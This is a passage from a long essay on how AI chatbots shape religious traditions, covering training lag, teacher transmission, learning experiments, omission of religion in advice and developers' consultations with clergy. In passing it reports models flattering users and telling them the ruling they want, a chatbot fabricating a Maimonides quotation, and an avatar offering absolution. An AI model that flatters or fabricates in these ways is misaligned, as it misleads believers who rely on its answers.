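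Handing the upkeep to a model would be risky for now. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites research in which models merged amendments into statutes. The merged text matched the official text exactly in 50 percent of cases with a single amendment and 21 percent of cases with a chain of amendments.

The problem is harder in Sunni law and halakhah, where no court or pope can overrule a school. An editor could record a mufti's ruling and its date but could seldom mark an earlier ruling as superseded.

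### Copyright and old translations

Copyright also tilts training data toward older texts. In the United States, it has expired on books published before 1931, so anyone may copy those books, post them online and put them in a training set. The *Catholic Encyclopedia* of the early twentieth century, which treats capital punishment as legitimate, is free on many websites. Benjamin Jowett's Victorian translations of Plato and the Jewish Publication Society's 1917 translation of the Hebrew Bible are too.

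Old translations carry old interpretations. James Legge, a nineteenth-century missionary who translated the Chinese classics, rendered the name of the ancient high deity Shangdi as "God", a choice that other missionaries disputed at the time. An English-speaking user who asks a chatbot about early Chinese religion may get Legge's reading without learning that it was controversial.

The effect is limited because developers have also trained on books still under copyright, and religious authorities tend to publish new rulings free of charge, as the Vatican does. Recent scholarship is more likely to be missing, because much of it is in journals and books that neither training crawlers nor search tools can open. A model may therefore have the text of a new ruling but little of the expert argument about it. It is not known how much this changes models' answers.

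### Whether a lag matters

Many jurists would not be troubled by a model whose training ended a year ago. On most questions a believer is likely to ask, nothing relevant will have changed since then. The Shafi'i position on the absent funeral prayer is more than a thousand years old, and al-Malibari, whom the Malaysian office cited in its pandemic fatwa, wrote in the sixteenth century.

The weighting may even be an advantage. A new ruling is only a proposal at first, so a chatbot that adopted each new opinion as soon as it was published would misreport what the tradition holds. If only a handful of scholars accept a new reading, it is fair to give it little weight.

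This defense works only to the extent that the number of documents reflects acceptance by qualified people. Often it doesn't, because websites copy one another and a reading may have spread mainly by word of mouth. Where a tradition has a recognized authority, the number of documents doesn't matter. The pope changed the Catechism with one paragraph, regardless of what the older books contain.

Delay does the most harm when a question has no precedent. The Malaysian worshipper needed a ruling while the mosques were closed, and a model without retrieval could at best have worked out for itself the analogy with confinement that the mufti drew.

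Autonomous weapons are a similar case. A model trained before *Magnifica Humanitas* could have reasoned from older principles that such weapons must spare civilians, which the encyclical also requires. But as The Dialog reports, Leo added new demands, including a clear chain of responsibility and a "moral timeframe" for judgment when AI speeds up military decisions. The model might have suggested something similar, but it could not have reported that the pope required it.

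Once an authority has ruled, a model with retrieval can report the ruling within hours. The more serious risk is that, before any ruling exists, people may accept a model's plausible extrapolation from old texts and stop bringing new questions to anyone who could rule on them. The model's outdated answers would then slow the tradition itself, much as critics have said legal codes and printed texts do. Only a count of new rulings over several years could show whether this was happening.

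## The view that AI weakens learning from teachers

People might lose something by asking a model instead of a teacher, even if the model reported every school's current ruling correctly. In *They look like religious teachers. But they’re AI — and millions are listening* (Anis, 2026), the Hindu monk Swami Sarvapriyananda says AI may help with information and training but "can't actually transmit spirituality".

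People who hold this view point to spirituality, which is hard to test for, but also to specific things teachers do. A teacher assesses the person asking, corrects a student over years and decides when the student is ready to teach. Teachers also answer for their mistakes, and good ones admit when they don't know.

### The old man and the young man

In a report in Abu Dawud's ninth-century collection, an old man asks the Prophet whether he may kiss his wife while fasting (some translations have "embrace"), and the Prophet allows it. A young man asks the same question, and the Prophet forbids it. The Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo retells the story in an article on whether a chatbot's answer can count as a fatwa, and comments that a machine can read a sentence but not the person in front of it.

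Jurists have usually explained the difference by self-control, since a young man is more likely to go on to intercourse, which breaks the fast. Neither man mentions his age in the report, but the Prophet could see it.

A chatbot developer could reply that once jurists had worked out the reason, they could express it as a general rule that kissing is a problem for anyone who might not stop there. A model can repeat that rule or ask the user's age before answering, which is probably good enough for this question.

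It works because someone has already identified the fact that matters. Suppose a man asks whether a divorce he pronounced in anger counts. Any manual for muftis would include the question of how many times the man has done this before, since a third divorce is final, and a model can generate that question too. Its input is much less likely to include the fact that the man tends to play down his temper, or that his wife came in last week with a different account.

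Atif and colleagues draw the same distinction between a school's established rulings and the more flexible fatwa, and they test models only on rulings. A model could get a perfect score on the law of fasting without being able to distinguish between the two men.

However, a teacher who gives two people different answers may have noticed a real difference between them, or may simply like one of them better. In the story, anyone can check the reason afterwards. When a teacher can't explain why the answers differ, an impersonal answer may be fairer.

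### Permission and responsibility

A teacher has usually watched a student handle questions for years before licensing them to issue fatwas. A test of an AI model covers a fixed list of questions, and nobody in the tradition has to vouch for the result.

In some roles, being authorized matters more than being accurate. *Resilience, Religion and Robots* (Fenton and Shannahan, 2026) describes "Father Justin", an avatar in priest's clothing that the American group Catholic Answers launched in 2024. It heard confessions and offered absolution. After users complained about its answers, which reportedly included approval of baptism with Gatorade, Catholic Answers turned it into a lay theologian. More accurate answers would not have solved the problem with absolution, because in Catholic teaching only a priest can give it.

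Responsibility for error is a religious matter in Islam as well as a legal one. According to another report in Abu Dawud, which Prothom Alo also cites, the sin of a fatwa given without knowledge falls on the person who gave it. The fourteenth-century jurist Ibn al-Qayyim described a mufti as signing on God's behalf. A mufti can bear this responsibility because he is *mukallaf*, a person whom God holds accountable, but a model is not. Researchers at the University of Babylon in Iraq point out that nobody has clearly settled who is to blame if a model's wrong answer breaks up a marriage.

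A court might one day hold the developer liable, which would give the developer a reason to be careful but also to post disclaimers. The Justin website has a disclaimer that the app is for "education and entertainment purposes only" and does not replace a good parish priest.

### "I don't know"

Malik ibn Anas, the founder of the Maliki school, once received a man who had travelled for six months to ask him a question. Malik said he didn't know. When the man asked what he should tell the people at home, Malik told him to say that Malik had said he didn't know. Atif and colleagues quote a jurists' proverb that whoever says "I don't know" has amassed half of knowledge.

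Students who see a teacher say he doesn't know something learn where his knowledge ends, and that a respected scholar can admit this in public. Prothom Alo contrasts such teachers with machines, which it says never hesitate.

This view is too strong. Atif and colleagues used a tenth of their questions to test whether six models would decline to answer when unsure. Prompts adapted from earlier research had little effect, so they strengthened the warnings. The basic version told the model that it would go to jail if it answered despite the slightest doubt. A stricter one added that the user would be imprisoned and fined for the model's mistakes. Gemini and the Arabic and English model Fanar were better at declining when unsure, while GPT-4o gave the most accurate answers overall.

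Models can therefore answer "I don't know", and newer ones may do so more often. But in this test, those answers depended heavily on a warning that an ordinary user wouldn't think to write. An operator could add the warning, but a chatbot that often declines to answer may lose users to one that doesn't.

### Effort as part of interpretation

The Arabic word for independent legal reasoning, *ijtihad*, comes from a root that means exertion. In a common classical definition, a jurist performs ijtihad when he uses all his capacity to seek a ruling. In a well-known report, a judge who exerts himself receives two rewards if he reaches the right answer and one if he gets it wrong, so the effort has some value even when the answer is mistaken.

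The biblical scholar Zoltán Schwáb raised a similar point about Christianity at a Cambridge conference where the Bible Society presented its research on Bible chatbots. According to Christian Today's *Concerns raised over theological bias in AI Bible chatbots*, he wondered whether "wrestling with the biblical text is often more important than receiving the answer". He suggested teaching people when to use AI and when not to, rather than having the Church reject it. He hoped future tools would show readers more interpretations and help them go deeper into their own tradition.

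Effort might matter because it makes people better interpreters, which experiments can test. It might also matter in itself, as a religious duty or a way of attending to God. Many Jews see Torah study this way, and no exam result could prove them wrong. On this view, a student who learned just as much with a chatbot could still have missed part of what study is for.

The argument from effort is strongest for people training to become scholars, and for traditions such as Protestantism that want every believer to read the text. It is weaker for ordinary Sunni believers, because jurists have generally expected them to follow a qualified scholar, not to practise ijtihad themselves. A shopkeeper who asks a mufti about the absent funeral prayer does no more interpretive work than one who asks ChatGPT.

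### What 28 religious leaders accept

Fenton and Shannahan of Coventry University interviewed 28 religious leaders in the UK in 2025, for about an hour each. Most were Christian, Muslims were the next largest group, and the rest were Hindu, Buddhist, Jewish or Sikh. They counted anyone with a role in a religious organisation as a leader, including a Catholic bishop, a trainee rabbi, university chaplains, policy advisers and tutors at Islamic colleges.

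Many of them already used AI, and there was broad support for using it to take minutes, write letters and design posters. One Hindu priest used it to calculate birth charts, which he considered 90 percent accurate, and found it good for teaching Vedic chants.

They disagreed about using AI for sermons and prayers. Some had used it for research, translation or drafting, while others felt that people should prepare worship themselves. One evangelical leader said, calling his opinion controversial, that many ministers should use ChatGPT more because their preaching "is not particularly good".

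Most interviewees accepted some uses of AI, but not for spiritual guidance or companionship. A Muslim leader and researcher said that knowledge comes "first and foremost" from scholars, and that AI can supplement this tradition but can't replace it. A Christian leader worried that AI would shortcut "spiritual formation" and leave people shallow. A Buddhist leader said that even a very well-programmed AI couldn't match the presence of someone who had spent years in contemplation. Another interviewee pointed out that churches supervise the people who give spiritual direction, partly to prevent abuse, and that someone talking to a chatbot alone has no such protection.

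Fenton and Shannahan mostly chose people who already knew something about AI, so the answers don't represent believers or even clergy in general. The leaders also have a stake, since chatbots might replace them as teachers. Their remarks are good evidence of which uses of AI informed clergy find acceptable, but much weaker evidence that people learn less when they use AI in ways those clergy reject.

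### Experiments on learning with AI

Experiments have tested that question directly, though in other subjects. In the largest well-known one, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) assigned nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school to practise mathematics in one of three ways. One group had only their books and notes, and another also had a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had a tutoring version, which used hints prepared with teachers and had instructions not to give away the answer.

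Students who used the ordinary chatbot scored 48 percent higher on the practice problems than the group without AI, and those who used the tutor scored 127 percent higher. Everyone then took an exam without help. Compared with the group without AI, the chatbot group scored 17 percent lower and the tutor group did about as well, despite its large advantage in practice.

A study of adults found something similar. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, an add-on for running several operations at once. All had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio and could search the web. Half, chosen at random, also had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Afterwards, everyone took a 27-point quiz without AI.

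The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, or about 15 percentage points. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, puts the averages at 50 percent with AI and 67 percent without, a slightly larger gap. The AI group was not significantly faster either. The difference in scores was greatest on questions about finding errors in code, perhaps because the group without AI had made more errors of its own. The typical programmer in that group ran into three, compared with one in the AI group.

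How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal.

| What programmers did with the assistant | Number of people | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% |
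| Had it repeatedly find or check errors | 4 | 24% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may have been more curious to begin with. Still, the table fits the result from Turkey, where a chatbot that made students do the thinking avoided the damage. A madrasa or law school that wanted to use AI could reasonably start with that kind of chatbot.

A ban on AI might be hard to enforce. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

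Research on legal work has mostly measured what people produce with AI rather than what they learn. Shen and Tamkin cite several studies, including one of legal question-answering, in which less skilled people gained the most from AI. Such studies don't show whether a trainee lawyer who writes a better memo with AI could write one without it. Shen and Tamkin also cite research on other writing tasks in which the improvement disappeared once people worked without AI.

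### From one hour to ten years

None of these experiments followed students of a religious tradition, and there are several reasons to be careful about applying them to one.

The most important limitation of Shen and Tamkin's study is that it compared people who had AI with people who worked alone. They list the lack of a group with human help as a limitation. The transmission argument, however, compares AI with teachers. A student whose teacher always supplies the answer, as many teachers do, might do just as badly on the quiz.

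The programmers were also paid a flat fee and told to finish as fast as they could. Someone who has chosen to spend ten years in a yeshiva has more reason to learn, and his study partners and teachers will notice if he can't explain a passage. One-hour experiments can't show whether an early loss in learning would disappear over a long training because somebody catches it, or grow if each year's work depends on the last.

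The quizzes in these studies also do not measure the kind of judgment that defenders of teachers care about most. Knowing how Trio handles errors is closer to knowing a school's rules on fasting than to recognising that the young man should get a different answer.

The finding about errors probably does carry over. A student mufti traditionally drafts answers and a teacher corrects them. If a model writes the drafts, the teacher corrects the model's reasoning, and the student may never find out what was wrong with his own.

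*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes why it is hard to measure how AI affects learning in general. Controlled studies can measure whether people are gaining an ability, but only on a small scale. Records of AI use cover huge numbers of people, but they show how people use the abilities they already have. The paper therefore does not conclude that AI is eroding learning at scale, and the same caution applies to claims about religious and legal training.

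Students could also learn less from their teachers even if no student uses a chatbot. Suppose a rabbi receives 400 questions a year, and a student who attends him for five years hears all 2,000. If people start taking three quarters of their questions to a chatbot, the student hears 500. These may be the harder and more instructive ones, so he might not lose three quarters of the benefit. But he would see fewer ordinary people with ordinary problems, and much of a rabbi's work is noticing when a problem only seems ordinary.

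### People without teachers, and teachers with AI

Many believers never had the kind of teacher this argument describes. One of the Buddhist leaders in the Coventry interviews thought AI useful for people coming to the religion because "we don't always have a teacher" at the centre. A convert with no teacher and no mosque in town may otherwise rely on a search engine or a stranger's videos, and a chatbot that patiently explains the basics may well be an improvement.

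This reply is convincing for people who have nobody to ask, but others have a choice. *From churches to chatbots* (Richter, 2026) describes Siraj Raval, an avowed atheist who regularly attends a church in Idaho. He asked an app that imitates Jesus about guilt and forgiveness, and found it better than reading the Bible. The effect on transmission depends on whether most users are more like the convert or Raval, which the number of users doesn't show.

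A chatbot could also lead people to a teacher. According to Fenton and Shannahan, the Catholic service Magisterium AI prompts users to consult a priest where necessary and is designed to avoid intimacy. Other chatbots are clumsier at this. In an article republished by Asia Times (2026), Fenton describes asking "Apostle Stephen", the chatbot of the Redeemed Christian Church of God, about the church's congregations in Coventry. It led him through a prayer for salvation but would not give him any details about the congregations without his name, email address and phone number.

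Teachers are also using AI. Justin Lester, a Baptist pastor in California, built a chatbot that draws on his sermons, and other leaders in his church use it to prepare lessons. The material still comes from him, so the chatbot may extend his teaching more than it replaces it. It is less clear whether the leaders who use it become better teachers, since they no longer have to work out a lesson from the sermon themselves.

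In 2023 Rabbi Josh Fixler of Houston played his congregation a recording of a sermon in his voice, then revealed that AI had written it. The sermon included a quotation attributed to the medieval scholar Maimonides that, as far as he could tell, the chatbot had made up. He hasn't repeated the experiment. His congregation was learning from a teacher in the ordinary sense, but depended on him to check the source.

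Fatwa institutions have started to include that check in their rules. According to Prothom Alo, Jordan's fatwa department approves of AI under a mufti's direct supervision, and Egypt's Dar al-Ifta accepts it as an aid for tasks such as calculating *zakat*, the obligatory alms. Such supervision needs muftis who can recognise a model's wrong answers. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the AI group fell furthest behind in finding errors.

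## The view that AI changes traditions in new directions

In the views described so far, AI mediation would reduce variety, new rulings or time with teachers. Other observers expect it mainly to reshape traditions. Believers might practise more individually, join new religious movements, defer to the people who build chatbots, or read old texts that almost nobody had access to before.

### Practice fitted to the individual

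Waleed Kadous leads the development of Ansari, an Islamic chatbot. In *The Coming Flood* (2026), he complains that the constitution Anthropic wrote to shape its Claude models focuses on the individual and contains little about community or belief. It does not mention the *ummah*, the worldwide community of Muslims. He also worries that models flatter users and focus on them rather than on their communities, so that believers drift toward a more individual practice.

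The way developers tune models gives some reason to expect this, because raters judge what suits one user and nobody scores answers on behalf of a congregation. Suppose a man asks how to mourn a grandmother who died abroad. He may prefer being told to spend a quiet hour with her photographs to being told to ask his imam about the absent funeral prayer, which takes up other people's time and could start an argument about what his school of Islamic law allows.

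In Islamic law, answers have long differed from person to person. Kadous (2026), in *Islamic Reflections on Anthropic's Constitution*, describes *taswir*, the stage at which a mufti works out what kind of case he has, and cites Ibn al-Qayyim's principle that fatwas change with time, place, conditions and customs. But a mufti is supposed to fit the ruling to the person's circumstances, while a sycophantic model may give people the ruling they want. Personalisation can also tie someone more closely to a school of law (*madhhab*). MuslimMatters' *Faith and Algorithms* (2025) mentions education platforms that tailor Islamic lessons to a student's level and madhhab.

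Kadous worries about a drift toward individual practice but offers no measurements of it. If he is right, the effective number of readings would probably rise, because neighbours who once followed the same imam would get different answers. They might also all have learned to choose by what suits them, and a count of readings would not show this change.

### New movements and old manuscripts

Beth Singler, an anthropologist at the University of Zurich, writes in *Identities, AI, Religion and Hope* that religious improvisation is "endemic", especially when a new technology inspires it. She notes that scholars have linked the rise of Spiritualism in the late nineteenth century to the telegraph. A current example is Theta Noir, a self-described spiritual collective that awaits a superintelligence with godlike powers.

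Another small community has formed around Leilan, a goddess whom its members believe they have met inside a language model. It grew out of a discovery in 2023 that certain odd strings of characters made a model produce unnerving output. AI-generated priestesses and theology professors now discuss her messages. Singler sent some of the AI professors' writing to theologian friends at Cambridge without saying where it came from. They disliked it intensely, and one wondered whether AI had helped to write it.

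Singler says people send her examples of supposed spiritual beings in chatbots every week. This suggests such experiences are not very rare, but it doesn't show how many people have them. Models tend to agree with their users, and people readily find personal meaning in general statements, as with horoscopes. Most of the new movements do not claim to speak for an older tradition. An established church would be more directly affected if a member believed a chatbot's messages were revelation and brought them to Bible study.

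Longbeard, the company behind the Catholic chatbot Magisterium AI, uses robots to scan old books and manuscripts near the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome. It then adds the texts to the library the chatbot uses to answer questions. Someone in Manila can therefore ask about a book that previously only a few scholars could consult.

This could counter narrowing. A minority reading in a codex that nobody has opened for a century is absent from a model's training text, but once the codex is scanned, retrieval can put that reading at the top of an answer. The reader may then give it more weight than it deserves, especially if the chatbot doesn't explain why later writers dropped it. Longbeard and its partners also have to decide which shelves to scan first.

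### Who chooses the sources

In Middle East Forum's *Who Controls the Fatwa in the AI Age?*, Mohammad Taha Ali, a postgraduate student in New Delhi, calls this kind of power "infrastructure authority". He means the ability to shape religious conduct by managing access to knowledge rather than by interpreting it. He expects scholars to remain authorities only to the extent that platforms pass on their views.

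Ali's article is an opinion piece, but it is easy to find people who have acquired this power quickly. According to Scientific American's *God Chatbots Offer Spiritual Insights on Demand. What Could Go Wrong?*, Raihan Khan was a 20-year-old student in Kolkata when he announced QuranGPT just before midnight on the first day of Ramadan in 2023. He needed no teacher's licence to launch it, and by the time he woke seven hours later, heavy traffic had crashed it.

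Ansari's developers have published its code so that scholars can inspect it. Before answering, Ansari searches the Qur'an, collections of reports about the Prophet and encyclopedias of fiqh. Choosing those books already involves some interpretation. An educator who tried it wrote in a comment on the MuslimMatters article that Ansari's answer defended the literal truth of a report that Adam was sixty cubits (about 90 feet) tall. He wrote that ordinary ChatGPT's answer at least included the possibility that the story came from Israelite legend. Another reader suggested that the height described Adam in paradise rather than on earth. A single comment is weak evidence about Ansari, but a library of standard works could well bias answers toward one side of a debate that Muslims are still having.

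### Religion in everyday advice

A tradition can also lose its place in people's lives without anyone misreading it. Even if a model can report every school's position on the absent funeral prayer, a man who asks only how to cope with his grandmother's death may get advice about friends, journals and therapists, and never learn that the prayer exists. Accuracy tests would not detect this omission, because nothing in the answer is wrong.

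Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) set out to measure such omissions in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*. They work mostly at four religious universities in the United States: Brigham Young, Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva. They started with 343 questions that do not mention religion but on which religious traditions can offer guidance, such as whether friends may lie to each other or how to save a marriage after infidelity. Of these, 205 came from real ChatGPT conversations and the rest from religious materials and researchers, including 60 from Latter-day Saint sources.

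In May 2026, 1,125 US adults each rated ten of the questions on whether they would expect an answer to refer to religious ideas, practices or leaders, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). The AllFaith benchmark consists of the 150 questions on which these expectations differed most from what models did.

They asked each of 27 models every question once, with no other instructions. Another model judged the answers and gave full credit for even a passing mention of prayer or of talking to an imam. On average, only about 8 percent of answers received full credit. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* gives figures for three topics.

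| Topic | How often people expected religion in an answer | How often models mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Grief and loss | 59% | 16% |
| Family, parenting and forgiveness | 55% | 10% |
| Ethics, such as lying to friends | 45% | 5% |

Axios and the announcement from BYU both describe results for 14 models rather than 27, so these figures may not cover the whole set.

The gap is real but probably smaller than it looks. The researchers picked the 150 questions for their large mismatches, so the gap on them is bound to be wider than on the original 343. Only about 33 people rated each question, so chance alone would typically move the share of raters expecting religion by about 9 percentage points. Picking the widest gaps favors questions where chance pushed that share up.

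The researchers calculated the correlation between people's expectations and models' behavior on all 343 questions, so it does not depend on this selection. It was 0.257, which means expectations account for only about 7 percent of the variation in how much models mention religion. But the ratings hardly varied from topic to topic, which also tends to lower a correlation.

The survey also leaves it unclear what people expected of a chatbot, because it asked about questions that might come up "between two ordinary people". Someone might expect a neighbor to mention prayer without wanting a chatbot to. The typical rating was about 3, or "maybe", so the percentages depend on how one counts the maybes. The judging may also have been strict, since one sample answer scored zero although it recommended talking to a therapist, counselor, "spiritual advisor" or mentor.

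Wingate and colleagues conclude that models bring up religion more readily for abstract questions about death or truth than for practical ones about grief or marriage. Their results do not clearly support this. They list grief among the lowest-scoring topics in one place and among the higher-scoring ones in another. Axios's figures also put grief highest of the three.

The main objection to the study is that a question that doesn't ask about religion need not get a religious answer. Someone who asks how to get over heartbreak may be an atheist or belong to a different religion from the one the model mentions. Wingate and colleagues acknowledge that too much religion could feel like proselytizing. They suggest that models mention religion as one possible resource or ask whether the user would like a religious perspective. They also argue that secular advice isn't automatically neutral.

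The objection is convincing for some of the questions. One is how old the universe is, and "13.8 billion years" answers it. The objection is weaker when a user writes that he made a lot of mistakes last year and asks what to do, because several traditions have practices of confession and repentance for this. If an answer already lists people to talk to, leaving out clergy is as much a choice as including them.

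Models can mention religion more often than most do, since Grok 4.20 did so noticeably more than the others. They can also favor particular faiths when religion comes up. In a companion study that BYU describes, nearly every model subtly encouraged conversion to Catholicism and discouraged conversion to the Jehovah's Witnesses.

The AllFaith study does not compare AI advice with the advice people got before. Friends and search engines may mention religion just as rarely. The study gives good reason to think that models seldom bring religion into everyday advice, but it provides no evidence yet that anyone prays less as a result.

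### What companies ask religious thinkers

Some AI developers are consulting religious thinkers. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* says the company has met scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, mainly to learn how good character forms. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI also sent representatives to a "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable in New York.

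Webb Keane, the anthropologist who objects to treating religion as a rule book, doubts that principles can be separated from the "messy, practical, ad hoc" ways in which people live their religion. Others quoted in the same New Indian Express story were more favorable. Meghan Sullivan, a Notre Dame philosopher who attended one of Anthropic's meetings, found the company's engagement with religion more rigorous than that of other technology companies she had talked to.

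Greg Cootsona, a Presbyterian minister who greatly admired the staff he met at Anthropic, gives an example of Keane's problem in AI and Faith's *Near the Room Where it Happens*. It comes from a discussion of what Claude should say to users in despair. At another meeting, a Catholic had suggested reminding them that they are children of God and can find a way back through repentance. A Buddhist had said that the trouble is attachment, and that we have no soul. Someone proposed training Claude to integrate the two, and Cootsona wondered how anyone could. Without the doctrines, little remains except advice to be less hard on oneself, which neither of them gave.

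Developers can more easily use themes that traditions share. In Religion News Service's *I went to Anthropic's ethics gathering* (2026), the Baha'i investor Jenna Nicholas recalls hearing the idea that people are made for community from Baha'i, Confucian, Christian and Sikh perspectives. A developer could safely put that idea into a model's constitution, but it wouldn't help the model tell those four traditions apart.

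In these conversations, scholars of neuroscience and character formation described how a mentor can act as an outside conscience. Anthropic used the idea to build a tool that Claude could call during a task to get a short reminder of its own ethical commitments. Misaligned behavior fell markedly on several internal tests, though Anthropic doesn't yet know how much of this came from the reminder and how much from pausing to call the tool. The tool may well make Claude safer, but it does only part of what a mentor does, because a mentor can also tell a student something that the student doesn't already believe.

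Adherents of a tradition also extract principles from it. Kadous recommends Islamic legal maxims to Anthropic as "portable, composable" aids to decision-making, including the maxim that preventing harm takes precedence over securing benefit. Jurists themselves compiled such maxims centuries ago. Keane's criticism therefore seems strongest where a principle is used without the people who know how to apply it. Kadous partly answers this criticism by also recommending taswir, which is a procedure rather than a principle.

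Participants have mostly defended the meetings as sincere. Beliefnet (2026) reports that some Christians at first wondered whether Anthropic was looking for political allies. The ethicist Brian Patrick Green, a participant, rejects the charge of "ethics washing" in Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*, but he also says that people in his meeting were unsure what to do with what they had heard. Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, thinks it may be more useful to judge companies by their conduct and incentives than by their sincerity.

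Both Keane and the participants could be right, since a company can listen carefully and still end up with a list of agreeable principles. The constitution that Kadous found too individualist dates from January 2026, before these meetings, so a later version would be a better test of what the meetings achieved.

### Development or distortion

Paolo Carozza calls healthy change in a tradition "organic", a word that is little help in deciding a particular case. Traditions have more precise standards of their own. Under Ibn al-Qayyim's principle, a mufti who departs from an older fatwa should be able to point to something that has changed, as the Malaysian office did with the closed mosques. The Catholic theologian John Henry Newman argued in 1845 that a true development preserves earlier teaching, while a corruption reverses it. Both standards require somebody to give a reason that the tradition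 recognises and that other members can then dispute.

Recovered texts probably meet such standards most easily. Moses Isserles, a sixteenth-century authority on halakhah, held that a judge need not follow later authorities if an early ruling they had not seen comes to light, because they might have changed their minds had they known of it. But in the twentieth century, the rabbi known as the Hazon Ish distrusted newly found manuscripts because no line of teachers had handed them down, and he would presumably have had similar doubts about texts recovered with Longbeard's robots.

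One could test a model's individual answers by describing two people in identical circumstances who hope for opposite rulings. If the model gives each person the ruling he wants, no jurist could defend the difference as fitting the law to the case. Giving different answers to people in different circumstances, however, is roughly what muftis do.

Many Muslims would accept Ansari as a guide to the sources but object if people treated its answers as fatwas. MuslimMatters reports that Al-Azhar and the International Islamic Fiqh Academy agree that AI cannot replace a jurist. Open code helps because scholars can only challenge a choice of sources they can see. Christians would more likely call Theta Noir a different religion than a distortion of their own.

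Omission is the hardest case, because nobody has proposed a change that others could reject. Adherents may not agree that the omission is a loss. Most of the religious leaders whom Fenton and Shannahan interviewed did not want AI to give spiritual guidance. Some might therefore be glad if a chatbot left God out, as long as it mentioned that the user could talk to a priest or an imam.

The standards believers use to judge a tradition can also change along with it. Tomoko Masuzawa, a scholar of religion, told the Associated Press that people who practised Buddhism and Hinduism did not see them as clearly bounded traditions before European scholars arrived. Many Buddhists and Hindus now use those categories themselves. If AI changes how believers choose among readings, the people who later judge that change will have grown up with it and may see nothing wrong with it.

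## The view that traditions will absorb AI

Some observers expect traditions to absorb AI as Buddhism and Hinduism absorbed the categories of European scholars while remaining living traditions. Beth Singler told the Swiss broadcaster SRF that religions have always been good at using technical advances that helped them communicate. People who hold this view can accept that chatbots make mistakes or favor some readings. They argue that traditions already have methods for dealing with powerful outside sources, some of them nearly two thousand years old.

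### An oven and a voice from heaven

The Talmud, a compilation of rabbinic debate, includes a story about the "oven of Akhnai", a clay oven cut into rings and rebuilt with sand between them. Rabbi Eliezer holds that it can't become ritually impure, and the other sages hold that it can. When his arguments fail, Eliezer says that a carob tree will prove him right, and the tree moves a hundred cubits. The sages answer that a tree proves nothing. A stream then runs backwards and the walls of the study house begin to lean, but the sages still aren't persuaded. Finally, a voice from heaven asks why they are arguing with Eliezer, since he is always right about the law. Rabbi Joshua responds by quoting Deuteronomy: "It is not in heaven." A later rabbi explains that God has already given the Torah, which requires judges to follow the majority.

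The sages hold that deciding the law is up to them, however well informed anyone else may be, and they do not claim that the voice is mistaken. On this view, a chatbot that had read every rabbinic text would have no more authority to decide the law than the voice does. Similarly, in common law, a professor may understand a case better than the judge, but only the judge's decision binds the parties.

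This explains why an AI answer isn't automatically a ruling, but people may not keep treating the two differently, because a community that can withhold authority from AI can also grant it. For example, Ahmad cites a news report on Dubai's launch of an AI fatwa service. Individuals grant authority more casually. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions, found that some users judged religious doctrines by asking AI and treated its responses as a kind of logical authority. Others told people to go back to God, scripture and human counsel. In *Generative AI Alignment with Hinduism's Theological Plurality and Sacred Representation* (2026), one interviewee objected that religious guidance depends on relational and spiritual knowledge, which AI lacks.

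### Why the Mishnah records losing opinions

At the end of the story of the oven, the sages burn everything that Eliezer had declared pure and excommunicate him. But his opinion survived in the Mishnah, the collection of rabbinic law from around the year 200, which gives his view of the oven next to theirs and cites him on many other questions.

The Mishnah records individual opinions even when the law follows the majority, and this record can help keep a question open or help close it. Eduyot 1:5 explains that a later court may prefer the minority opinion and can rely on the record to support it. In the next passage, Rabbi Judah gives nearly the opposite reason. If someone claims to have received the minority teaching from his own teacher, people can tell him that the sages considered it and rejected it.

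Common-law courts publish dissents, and later judges sometimes adopt them. In 1918 the US Supreme Court struck down a federal law against child labor, over a dissent by Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes. In 1941 the Court overruled that decision and called his dissent a classic.

If chatbots gave only majority readings for the next fifty years, minority readings in books like these would still be there for someone to take up. The record also ends up in training data, so a model can report Eliezer's view of the oven to anyone who asks. But a recorded opinion needs a reader with the training and standing to use it. Holmes's dissent was useful in 1941 because the justices had read it and could overrule the earlier case. The argument is also weaker for communities that teach mainly by word of mouth, where a reading can disappear with the last person who teaches it.

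### Ritual and presence

Andrew Davison, a theologian at Oxford, expects pastoral work to be among the jobs least threatened by AI. One reason is that many priests spend more time administering rituals than giving advice, and few believers want a chatbot to conduct a baptism or a funeral. A chatbot can explain how to wash a body and line up for the funeral prayer, but people still have to do both. A Jewish mourner who wants to say Kaddish, the mourner's prayer, traditionally needs a quorum of ten.

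Steven Croft, who spoke to Richter as bishop of Oxford, gave a theological reason why presence matters. Christians believe that God became a human person in Jesus, so for him Christianity is "inherently personal". Some participants in *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer* (2026) felt much the same about praying. One feared that a debate with an AI system could place it "between the user and God". Others liked having a private, impartial assistant from outside their social circle.

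People may also accept more from a machine than this argument assumes. A chapel in Switzerland put an AI avatar of Jesus in its confessional booth as part of an art installation. Some people thanked it when they finished, and Marco Schmid, a theologian at the church, told Richter he was surprised by how seriously people took it.

Ritual can protect a school's interpretation of the law as well as a community. When an imam in a Shafi'i mosque leads a funeral prayer in absentia, the worshippers learn that their school allows it, whatever a chatbot may have told them. But most disputed points of law never come up in public worship, so a man who prays at the mosque every Friday may still ask a chatbot about contracts, fasting or divorce.

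### Limits on new tools

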